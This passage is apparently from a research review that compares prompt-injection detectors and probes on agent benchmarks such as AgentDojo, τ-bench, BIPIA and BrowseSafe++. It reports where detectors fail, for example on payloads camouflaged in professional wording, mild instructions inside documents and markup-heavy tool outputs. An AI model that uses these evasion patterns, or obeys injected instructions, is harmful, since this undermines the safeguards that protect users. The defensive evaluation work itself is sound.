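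To produce the injected outputs, Liu placed one of AgentDojo's standard attacks at every point where the environment allows one, then repeated the same calls. Liu labelled an output injected if it differed from the clean run and harmless if it was identical. Liu had first tried searching each output for the text of the attack. But AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, which wraps long text over several lines, so the search missed every copy of one multi-line attack and labelled those outputs harmless.

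The second test set came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline and returns JSON. Replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu added 62 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark to product names, which a seller on a real marketplace could write. That gave 584 injected outputs. A third set, from the BIPIA benchmark, had 2,435 emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted and 1,200 without.

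Liu ran fifteen detectors and two LLM judges on all three sets. Most of the detectors are popular downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the rest are newer ones built for agents. Liu left out commercial detectors because their models are closed. The attacks are fixed templates, and an attacker who adapted to one detector would get more attacks past it, so the detection rates are upper bounds. Both sets of tools are simulations that return tidy records, while a real agent also reads long web pages, where Liu expects the absolute numbers to be different.

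### Good on one benchmark, poor on the next

The first three columns of figures give the detection rate at 1% FPR on each test set. The last two give the share of harmless tool outputs flagged at the default threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | AgentDojo (YAML) | τ-bench (JSON) | BIPIA (emails, tables, code) | AgentDojo false alarms | τ-bench false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
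| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – | 4.4% |
| Llama judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – | 5.4% |

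PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. A developer choosing from public comparisons could easily have picked it for an agent. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai tested open detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and found PIGuard effective against indirect injections, based on its results on BIPIA's emails and tables.

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, the 0.28 could be due to chance.

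The 2.1% is slightly misleading, because PIGuard detects most of AgentDojo's injections but can't separate them from some harmless outputs. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the injected outputs but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless ones. Some of those harmless outputs scored at the top of the scale, including a password confirmation that scored 1.00. To bring false alarms down to 1%, Liu had to raise the threshold above nearly all the harmless outputs, which also put it above almost every injected output.

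ProtectAI v2 has the same problem on AgentDojo, where it caught 58.6% of attacks at the default threshold. On BIPIA it really does miss the attacks, catching 9.0% at the default threshold. Its AUROC there was 0.32, which is worse than guessing.

The AgentDojo figures also depend on very few outputs. The test's 585 harmless outputs are 195 outputs that the attacks didn't reach, each counted once for each of three attack templates. One false alarm among 195 is 0.5% and two are just over 1%, so a detector's one or two worst mistakes determine its threshold. That makes some results unstable. Liu's 95% interval for the Llama judge runs from 27% to 75%. PIGuard's runs from 0% to 4.4%, so its rate is very probably low.

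### What the training data explains

PIGuard and Horizon-Labs are the only two detectors in the comparison whose developers have published enough for Liu to search their training data.

PIGuard's developers, Li and Liu, list about 61,000 harmless training examples and 15,700 injections. Roughly two thirds of the harmless examples come from collections of chat and instruction prompts, but the list also includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs, half harmless and half injected, each with its full email, table or programming answer. BIPIA splits its attacks into training and test halves. The Liu who compared detectors found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data and none from the test half.

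The 95.1% is for the test half alone, so PIGuard had not memorised those attacks. The figure for both halves together is only slightly higher, at 97.9%. The test attacks came from the same generator as the attacks PIGuard had seen in training, and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. About 31% of BIPIA's clean emails were also in the training data, which may have helped PIGuard give harmless inputs low scores.

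PIGuard's training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts that pair an attack with a generic sentence about a task. In the τ-bench test, all 62 appear inside product names in JSON. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those that carried one of the other nine, so training on an attack's text gave it no advantage when the attack appeared in a new context. Liu concludes that where a detector works depends on the form of its training inputs, not on overlap in the attacks themselves.

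The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion. The nine unfamiliar attacks come from the same benchmark as the other 53 and presumably read much like them, so training on the 53 could have helped with all 62. On BIPIA, under the opposite conditions, PIGuard also did about as well on unfamiliar attacks as on familiar ones. Both results make it unlikely that PIGuard depends on memorised attacks, but they don't separate the effect of an input's layout from the effects of its style and subject.

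Horizon-Labs' results also support Liu's explanation, since its training data includes injected documents and tool responses. It had the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms, and Liu found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in the five public collections of such text it was trained on. But Horizon-Labs is also newer and larger than PIGuard, with 308 million parameters to PIGuard's 184 million, and can read 2,048 tokens to PIGuard's 512. Training one model twice on the same attacks, once as bare prompts and once inside tool outputs, would isolate the effect of format, but Liu was testing finished detectors and couldn't do that.

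Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of the software company StackOne, come closer to this experiment in *AgentRedBench*. They trained a small encoder from the same DeBERTa family as PIGuard and ProtectAI v2, using 3,730 examples of what agents read from business tools such as Gmail and Jira. Of these, 660 contained injections. They then tested the encoder on attacks in four tools left out of the training.

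| Detector | Injected responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dingeto and Leeney's encoder | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | not given |

A small encoder can learn to screen tool outputs from surprisingly little data, but the 99.2% detection rate overstates its performance. The same two Claude models wrote the attacks for training and testing, and those attacks share recurring phrases that a small model can pick up. When models from OpenAI and Google wrote the attacks, detection fell to 85.5% and 90.0%. The test also included only 110 harmless responses, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.7%.

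Prompt Guard 2's score of zero is harder to explain by the form of the text, because Liu measured 60.9% for the same version on AgentDojo, which also consists of tool outputs. Some of the difference may come from the threshold, since Dingeto and Leeney kept the default and Liu tuned it. Dingeto and Leeney also deliberately avoided blunt commands addressed to the model, which AgentDojo uses as its attacks.

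Prompt Guard 2 is a partial exception to this explanation in Liu's test. Meta's documentation doesn't mention training on agent data, yet the larger version caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks and raised hardly any false alarms. The training data isn't public, so nobody outside Meta can check whether it included similar data.

Prismor's developers trained it on two collections of injected prompts, yet it caught 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo's YAML. Liu attributes this to AgentDojo's commands, which resemble the direct injections in such collections, unlike the attacks in τ-bench and BIPIA. If that is right, Prismor caught the injections because their commands resembled its training data, and the surrounding YAML did little to hinder detection.

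Detection also depended on what the attack asked for. BIPIA groups its attacks by goal, and nearly every detector did worst on requests for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

The judges also had blind spots. The Qwen judge caught 69% of one group of code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that change how a model answers the user's own question. This may be because Liu asked the judge about actions and tasks that the user didn't request, but Liu tried only one prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four prompts with a Llama judge, which caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections depending on the prompt. With the prompt that reached 93%, the judge also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

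### Alarms on harmless markup

A low false-alarm rate on prose doesn't reliably predict a low rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. The web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, which contains only the plain text extracted from each page, so the 0.5% doesn't measure false alarms on HTML.

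Liu also tested passages from READMEs, the introductory pages of software projects, with their markup intact. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of them. The flagged passages were full of tables, badges and links but contained no instructions that would justify an alarm. Stripping the markup lowered PIGuard's rate to 5.6% and ProtectAI v2's from 9.8% to 4.2%.

Tool outputs gave a similar result. In YAML, every value has a key, a label such as `notice:` before the library's opening hours. Removing the keys from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its detection rate at the default threshold (73.1% before, 74.3% after). By this measure, markup accounts for about three quarters of PIGuard's false alarms on READMEs, and keys account for about two thirds of those on AgentDojo's outputs.

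PIGuard's training data suggests a plausible reason. Li and Liu added 435 examples for neglected formats such as JSON, with 23 for most formats. All of them were injections, and the harmless data has no matching set. A model trained on this data could learn to treat brackets and keys themselves as slightly suspicious. BrowseSafe-Guard's training data avoids this problem by pairing every injected page with a matching clean one.

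Li and Liu saw that adding the 435 examples raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0% but lowered accuracy on harmless sentences containing words typical of injections, such as "ignore", from 75.2% to 64.3%. They raised that accuracy to 87.3% by generating harmless sentences around the words that set off false alarms and training the model again. This fix targeted words, and they didn't test harmless JSON or HTML separately, so they had no results that would have shown the false alarms on tool outputs.

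Removing the keys, the most obvious formatting, did much less for detection at 1% FPR. PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Detection stayed low because 13 of the 195 harmless outputs (6.7%) still caused false alarms, and the threshold has to be high enough to exclude all but one of them to meet the 1% limit. Even without their keys, those outputs evidently score higher than nearly all the injected ones.

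Labeling the type of text given to a detector had a larger effect on false alarms. When Liu used Sheltron's source tag to mark outputs as tool results instead of "other", the detector's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection rose from 92.3% to 95.2% on τ-bench but dropped from 30.3% to 20.1% on AgentDojo.

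False alarms are fairly predictable. A detector that raised many on AgentDojo usually raised many on τ-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Prismor was one exception, with a rate of 6.5% on one and 46.2% on the other. Developers can also measure false alarms without any attacks. Liu recommends recording what the agent's own tools return in normal use and running the detector on it.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

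Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless tool outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the 339 outputs, and the 97 tasks have about 3.5 outputs each. If false alarms were random, the chance of a task having none would be 0.705 to the power of 3.5, or about 29%, so PIGuard would block about 71% of tasks. It blocked 59.8%.

Differences in task length may be one reason for the gap. Suppose half the tasks had one output and the other half had six. The average would still be 3.5 outputs per task, but PIGuard would block 29.5% of the short tasks and 88% of the long ones, or 59% overall. Many of the false alarms would occur in long tasks that were already blocked, so they wouldn't increase the number of blocked tasks.

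The other possible reason is that false alarms cluster. Tasks of one kind call the same tools, so a detector that wrongly flags one calendar listing will probably flag the next. Liu doesn't separate the two effects, but other detectors' results on the same 97 tasks give a hint. The number of false alarms and the rate expected at random are calculated here from Liu's percentages.

| Detector | False alarms in 339 outputs | Tasks blocked if alarms were random | Tasks blocked |
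| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 100 | 71% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 102 | 71% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 108 | 74% | 53.6% |

Task length varied equally for all three detectors, yet ProtectAI v2 came within about two points of the random estimate. Unless ProtectAI v2's false alarms happen to be spread unusually evenly, PIGuard's gap from that estimate comes mostly from false alarms clustering in the same tasks, with little due to task length. PIGuard's 100 false alarms fell in 58 tasks, while ProtectAI v2's 102 fell in 67.

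The outputs show a sign of such clustering. PIGuard flagged 39 of the 195 outputs that the attacks didn't reach (20%). The other 61 false alarms were among the clean versions of the remaining 144 outputs (42%), which contain text that an outsider could have written, such as emails and event descriptions. Tasks that involve reading other people's text were therefore probably blocked far more often than the rest. The harmless side of the detection test also leaves out those 144 outputs, which made it easier for PIGuard than real use would be.

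The blocked-task figures are estimates of what a deployment would lose, because the replay didn't include an agent. An agent might well finish its task after losing a one-line confirmation, which would make the real losses lower. But a real agent also strays from the ideal sequence of calls by repeating searches and opening the wrong files, and each extra output is another chance for a false alarm.

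### Holding out whole datasets

PIGuard's high score on BIPIA is an example of a problem that Fomin studied on a larger scale. Researchers normally test a classifier on examples held back from training, but those examples come from the same datasets as the training data, so the classifier can do well by learning what each dataset looks like. For example, if every email in the training data is harmless and every role-play prompt is an attack, the classifier only has to tell emails from role-play prompts.

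Fomin gathered 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four language models. In the standard test, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. The AUROC fell to 0.912, so the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, the AUROC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

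A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so for those, knowing the source is enough to label the prompt. But on five datasets that contain a real mixture of both, the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points.

Biswas cites an evaluation that also leaves out one dataset at a time, to check whether a threshold chosen on some datasets holds on another. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) keeps all reworded or disguised versions of an example together, in either the training data or the test data. This prevents a detector from being tested on near copies of its training examples, but the detector can still learn what a dataset's examples look like.

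Leaving a dataset out of training removes its layout, subject matter, typical length and phrasing together, so the drop Fomin reports can't be attributed to formatting alone. Training data alone also doesn't easily explain the results on InjecAgent, whose attacks sit inside tool responses. With that dataset left out, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B still caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the one for Qwen-3.5-2B, trained on the same remaining datasets, caught none.

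Fomin also ran ProtectAI v2 as released on three datasets of indirect injections, where it caught 8.0%. Liu measured a similar rate on BIPIA (9.0%), as did Dingeto and Leeney on business tools (9.8%), though more than half of Fomin's indirect injections also come from BIPIA.

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier rely less on the source of its examples, such as giving small datasets more weight or penalising the classifier for recognising a dataset. The best raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points. The worst, which deleted the signals that best identified each dataset, lowered it by 1.75 points overall and cut detection of InjecAgent's attacks by 34.4 points. Some of those signals apparently also helped the classifier detect attacks.

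## Is it the formatting or the wording that detectors miss?

Fomin's left-out datasets differed from the rest in phrasing as well as layout, so the results could also mean that detectors react mainly to alarming wording, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Mildly worded payloads would then get past them in any format. This matters to developers because stripping markup before the check only helps if the markup causes the misses.

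A decisive experiment would test one request in a blunt and a mild wording, each in plain text and in HTML. The mild version should score low in both formats if wording is the problem, and both versions should score low in HTML if formatting is the problem. Each of the main studies covers only some of these four combinations.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

Wording alone can cause detectors to flag harmless prompts. NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. Biswas ran detectors on it at thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts, and the larger and smaller versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%. An LLM judge based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model flagged only 3%.

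The same sensitivity helps detectors catch attacks. When Biswas added a sentence full of typical injection vocabulary to about 210 injections, ProtectAI v2's miss rate fell from 68% to 19%, and the larger Prompt Guard 2's fell from 56% to 4%. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) traces this sensitivity to training data in which such vocabulary appears only in attacks.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in main models trained to refuse injections. Adding one word common in attacks to harmless prompts raised false refusals by up to 50%, while random technical terms of similar length had no such effect.

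Position mattered too. Li and colleagues gave the models pairs of harmless questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A version of Llama 3 trained with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. The training data for such defences often puts attacks late in the prompt, so the model had apparently learned to treat whatever came last as an attack. Moving a payload into a document usually changes the payload's position too, so the document's own effect is harder to isolate.

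### Mild instructions, alone and in documents

Biswas tested wording and setting together, using injections from BIPIA. Biswas sorted these into 60 harmful ones, which involve scams or misinformation, and 150 mild ones, which change how the model answers, for example by making it translate or encode its reply. Biswas left out BIPIA's requests for ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book, because these should arguably get a low score from a detector.

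Biswas then scored both kinds of instructions, alone and inside a fixed set of documents. The table gives the average scores and the threshold at which each detector flags an input.

| Detector | Threshold | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document | Mild, alone | Mild, in a document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.028 | 0.226 | 0.086 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
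| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

ProtectAI v2's score for a mild instruction fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when the instruction was placed inside a document. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored mild instructions near zero in both settings, and the smaller one never scored any input above 0.06.

Putting an instruction inside a document makes the input longer, and length alone might have lowered ProtectAI v2's score. To check, Biswas surrounded the same mild instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent harmless document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, the average score was 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the padding, so length can't explain the difference. Prompt Guard 2's scores stayed near zero at every length with both kinds of text. The 512-token limit can't explain the misses either, since the longest BIPIA input that Biswas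 measured had 206 tokens.

Average scores don't show how many injections a detector catches, especially with thresholds this low. The larger Prompt Guard 2's average of 0.005 for mild instructions in documents is slightly above its threshold, even though it looks like a clear miss. The next table gives the share of inputs flagged when Biswas applied the same thresholds to BIPIA's documents.

| Detector | Harmful injections caught | Mild injections caught | Harmless documents flagged |
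| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 35% | 31% | 40% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 78% | 31% | 15% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 judge | 53% | 20% | 0.1% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged harmless documents more often than documents with injections, so its 31% is no sign of skill.

The mild injections were real threats to an unprotected model. Two small Qwen2.5 models followed 41% and 43% of the injections overall. They followed the ones that ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed about as often as the ones those detectors caught. Biswas also found that rewording injections to read like ordinary prose made the detectors miss more of them but made the injections less effective.

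### Does "content, not structure" hold?

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to "content, not structure", meaning they react to harmful text but fail to detect that someone has planted an instruction in a document. The larger Prompt Guard 2 fits this description fairly well. It caught 78% of the harmful injections and 31% of the mild ones. With a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless documents, it caught 32% and 4%, so a poorly chosen threshold doesn't explain the gap.

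ProtectAI v2 doesn't fit the explanation that detectors respond to harmful content. When the instructions stood alone, it gave the mild ones more than twice the score of the harmful ones, and inside documents it scored the two kinds about the same. It missed 80% of the misinformation but only 57% of the requests to encode the reply. The surrounding text affected its scores most, and Biswas describes this detector's failure separately, as camouflage by context.

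Wording made little difference to how well the LLM judge ranked inputs, with an AUROC of 0.93 for harmful injections and 0.91 for mild ones. It caught only 20% of the mild ones because Biswas had chosen its threshold using short prompts, and the scores for documents fell in a different range. A developer could fix much of that by choosing a new threshold. This would not help ProtectAI v2, because a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless documents misses nearly all the injections, as in Liu's test on BIPIA.

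"Structure" in this study means placing an instruction inside a document. Biswas tested only plain-text documents and didn't compare them with marked-up versions. The results show that detectors can miss injections even when there is no HTML or JSON, which limits how much formatting can explain, but they don't rule out an effect from formatting. ProtectAI v2's score changed with the text around the instruction, which makes such an effect more likely. It's hard to guess whether a page full of tags would lower the score, as coherent prose did, or raise it, as padding did.

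The documents were also unlike most of what an agent reads. Half of the BIPIA inputs that Biswas measured, each made up of a document and its injection, were 19 tokens or shorter, about one sentence. All of the injections came at the end. Biswas calls the two-by-two test exploratory because the idea for it came after the main results, and recommends repeating it with other detectors and data.

Harmful and mild attacks, such as a scam and an order to translate the reply, differ in purpose as well as tone, so either difference could explain the gap for Prompt Guard 2. Liu's finding that detection depends on what an attack asks for raises the same doubt.

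Prompt Guard 2's near-zero scores may have a simpler explanation. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model labels a prompt malicious only if the prompt explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful. The model is therefore not designed to flag a mild instruction in an email. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it found that goal "too broad to be useful". Biswas recommends a similar goal, training detectors to recognise planted instructions regardless of harm.

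### The same goal in professional language

*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) builds on a May 2026 experiment that changed the wording of injected payloads but kept the attacker's goal the same. The experiment covered 45 tasks, each with a document in a field such as finance or law. Each payload had a blunt version, written as an override command, and a camouflaged version, written in the document's own professional vocabulary. The detectors were language models prompted with a few examples of injections. Detection fell from 93.8% for the blunt payloads to 9.7% for the camouflaged ones with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 100% to 55.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

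This is the strongest evidence for the wording explanation, because the markup didn't change. But both models were already small and dated in May 2026, as readers objected at the time, and the better one had a much smaller gap. Adding one camouflaged example per field to the detection prompt nearly closed the gap for Gemini but did little for Llama. A current frontier model might do considerably better, but the experiment didn't include one.

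Some of the camouflaged payloads also only loosely fit the definition of prompt injection. Pai describes them as malicious conclusions presented with professional authority. A false conclusion in a financial document can mislead a model without instructing it to do anything, much like the invented experience hidden in résumés. A detector that looks for instructions may find nothing to flag in such a document.

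The experiment also included Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which caught none of the camouflaged payloads. In June, Pai wrote that it had caught the blunt ones, which would suggest that mild wording had defeated it too. Pai (2026) later corrected this in *PARSE*. Llama Guard 3 sorts text by categories of harmful content and doesn't look for injections, and it had caught only 11.1% of the blunt payloads. The drop was therefore 11 points, compared with 84 for the Llama-based detector. Because Llama Guard 3 missed nearly everything in both wordings, its results provide very little evidence about the effect of wording. The test had also used substitutes for the camouflaged payloads, because the experiment's logs hadn't kept the originals.

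The *PARSE* paper also suggests that a newer model can recognise mild payloads when it knows what kind of document it is reading. Pai gave Claude Haiku 4.5 this information and had it score each sentence of real documents from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be part of an injection. Sentences from camouflaged payloads averaged 0.406 and legitimate ones 0.019. Legitimate sentences with words like "shall" and "must" averaged 0.022, so commanding language alone didn't mislead the model. Still, only 42% of the payload sentences reached 0.6, the level Pai treats as high risk. The scores cover the 84 of 122 documents that still had usable records, and another Claude model had written the payloads.

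Whether blunt or camouflaged wording is more dangerous depends on the model. In Pai's June tests without any defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the blunt payloads and 14.4% of the camouflaged ones. Llama 3.1 8B followed the two kinds about equally often (21.1% and 22.2%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed more of the blunt ones (38.9%, compared with 21.1% of the camouflaged ones). For a main model like Haiku, a detector that catches only blunt commands would mostly catch attacks that would have failed anyway.

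Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a version of this problem in detectors that read a main model's internal activity. They tested five methods on 2,000 attacks per model and compared them with 1,000 harmless inputs in the same prompt template, so the template couldn't serve as a clue. PIShield, which learns from examples of clean and injected prompts, was better at detecting attacks that the model ignored. On a Qwen3.6 model, its AUROC was 0.90 for failed attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention has moved away from the user's task, showed the opposite pattern, with 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones. PIShield may be picking up blunt phrasing that the main model also recognises, but Gupta and Tembey didn't sort the attacks by wording.

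### Matched cases for probes

Fomin's classifiers were probes, which read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Probes need little extra computation because the agent's model has already computed the activations, but Fomin found that they can learn the wrong clues. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested what probes had learned by changing one part of an attack at a time.

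They ran six open models as agents in AgentDojo and built five versions of the same moment, just after the agent had read a tool output:

- The real attack is a request from the attacker inside a block with opening and closing tags. The block also contains a message to the agent, signed with the user's name.
- The plain-text attack is the same request without the block.
- The look-alike is the same block with a harmless notice in place of the request.
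- The harmless instruction is a sentence for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The clean twin is the same moment in a run without an attack.

A good probe would flag the first two and ignore the rest. Kale and Vishwanath first trained probes the standard way, using only runs that contained attacks and taking the harmless examples from other moments in those runs. They then added clean twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data and trained new probes. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models at a threshold of 0.5. The figures for real attacks cover only those that fooled the agent.

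| Test case | Standard training, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Standard training, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real attack | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |

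The standard probes flagged 98% of look-alikes, but they also flagged 80% of the clean twins, which contain neither the block nor the request. Most of the alarms on look-alikes must therefore come from something other than the formatting. Kale and Vishwanath found that the main cause was position. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and make tool outputs longer. A simple classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the standard test in familiar applications.

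A stricter threshold, which Kale and Vishwanath set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, separates the effects more clearly. At that threshold, the standard probes flagged 79% of the successful attacks, 22% of the look-alikes and 14% of the harmless instructions in familiar applications. The attacker's request evidently mattered most, but the block still caused many false alarms.

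The block also made attacks easier to recognise. The standard probes distinguished the real attack from its clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the same request in plain text. If markup simply hid payloads, removing it should have made them easier to detect. But this block is a poor test of markup because it contains both tags and sentences addressed to the agent. The look-alike keeps both, so Kale and Vishwanath's "formatting" includes some of the wording that would be responsible under the rival explanation.

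The remedy depended on which clue the probe had learned. Kale and Vishwanath used a single type of classifier and added the new examples one kind at a time. Adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. Only the two together fixed both problems. The fix was also partly specific to the block used in training. When the researchers put harmless notices in two other attack templates, the probes with matched training still flagged 49% of the notices.

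At the stricter threshold, matched training cut false alarms on look-alikes, which are harmless notices in a layout attackers often use, from 22% to 2%. It cut false alarms on harmless instructions, such as a reminder about a laptop, only from 14% to 12%. None of the probes was trained on harmless instructions, and adding some to the training data might help.

These results come from probes on one benchmark, and Kale and Vishwanath didn't test Prompt Guard or any other released text detector. They did train a simple text filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, the filter flagged 81% of look-alikes with standard training but only 4% with matched training, while still catching 85% of plain-text attacks. In new applications, the filter with matched training caught none of the plain-text attacks at the default threshold. A text-only detector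 can therefore learn to ignore a familiar wrapper if its training includes harmless examples of it, but its threshold may not suit a new product. Testing the same injected words in different markup requires another kind of benchmark, such as Chen and colleagues', which presents the same page in several views.

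## Does a detector catch the same injection in HTML, Markdown and a screenshot?

Frontier models catch nearly the same share of injections in HTML and in Markdown, but several cheaper models miss many more in Markdown, which has less markup. These results come from BrowseSafe++, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. It keeps the words of each injection fixed and changes the format of the page.

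The benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. One page in each pair has an injection, and the other is a clean copy. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live website. The other 6,488 reuse injections from the original BrowseSafe benchmark, which has only HTML pages. Every page comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a full-page screenshot.

### Building the pairs

Chen and colleagues started with 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Each page had either been flagged by the agent's own injection classifier or matched one of 25 text patterns. After removing duplicates, the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, twice each, whether each page contained a working injection. They kept the 58,036 pages that got at least four yes votes out of six. A model then rewrote everything on each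 page except the injection to remove private details and real names. Each rewritten page has an attacked version, which includes the unchanged injection, and a clean version without it.

This selection favours injections that models can recognise. The benchmark leaves out any injection that the classifier and the patterns both missed, or that the three models voted down. GPT-5.5 helped select the injections and is also one of the sixteen models tested on them. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, advise against building matched examples with a model in the loop, because the test then reflects that model's quirks. Chen and colleagues label about 96% of the injections as explicit in style, so the benchmark has few of the camouflaged payloads that Pai studied.

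### Why matched pairs matter

Both pages in a matched pair have the same topic, layout and surrounding text, so a classifier cannot score well by recognising the source of a text. Fomin found that classifiers can use this shortcut in public datasets.

Gardner and colleagues call a group of closely matched examples a contrast set. They made small edits to the test examples of ten language datasets, most of which changed the correct answer, and models did up to 25% worse on the edited versions. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal that a model relies on the wrong clue but can't rule it out, since no set covers every possible change. *WAInjectBench* (2025) tested detectors on several views of web pages, but without matched clean pages.

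In each BrowseSafe++ pair, the attacked page has an extra passage where the clean page has nothing, so a detector could still learn to spot inserted passages instead of instructions. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *WARD* by inserting harmless text into pages through the same channels as the attacks, such as banners and comments. Chen and colleagues report no such control for BrowseSafe++. They also don't report whether a model can tell inserted text from original text, a check that *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) describes for edited sentences.

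### Results for the three text views

Each of the sixteen models received one view of a page and the detection prompt from the original BrowseSafe, but not the user's task. Chen and colleagues rank the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pages that contain an injection) with recall (the share of attacked pages that the model flags).

GPT-6 Astra, for example, flagged 96.5% of the attacked HTML pages (its recall) and 14.3% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision is 96.5 / (96.5 + 14.3), or 87.1%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 87.1 × 96.5 / (87.1 + 96.5), or about 91.6. This F1 score holds only when half of all pages contain an injection. If one page in 1,000 did, fewer than 1% of the pages Astra flagged would contain one.

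The table gives F1 and the false-positive rate for the main models and for BrowseSafe-Guard, the detector that Chen and colleagues trained.

| Detector | F1, HTML | F1, Markdown | F1, accessibility tree | FPR, HTML | FPR, Markdown | FPR, accessibility tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 93.26 | 92.98 | 1.35% | 7.40% | 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 91.30 | 91.55 | 14.32% | 15.10% | 13.82% |
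| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 88.96 | 89.67 | 20.99% | 21.21% | 19.13% |
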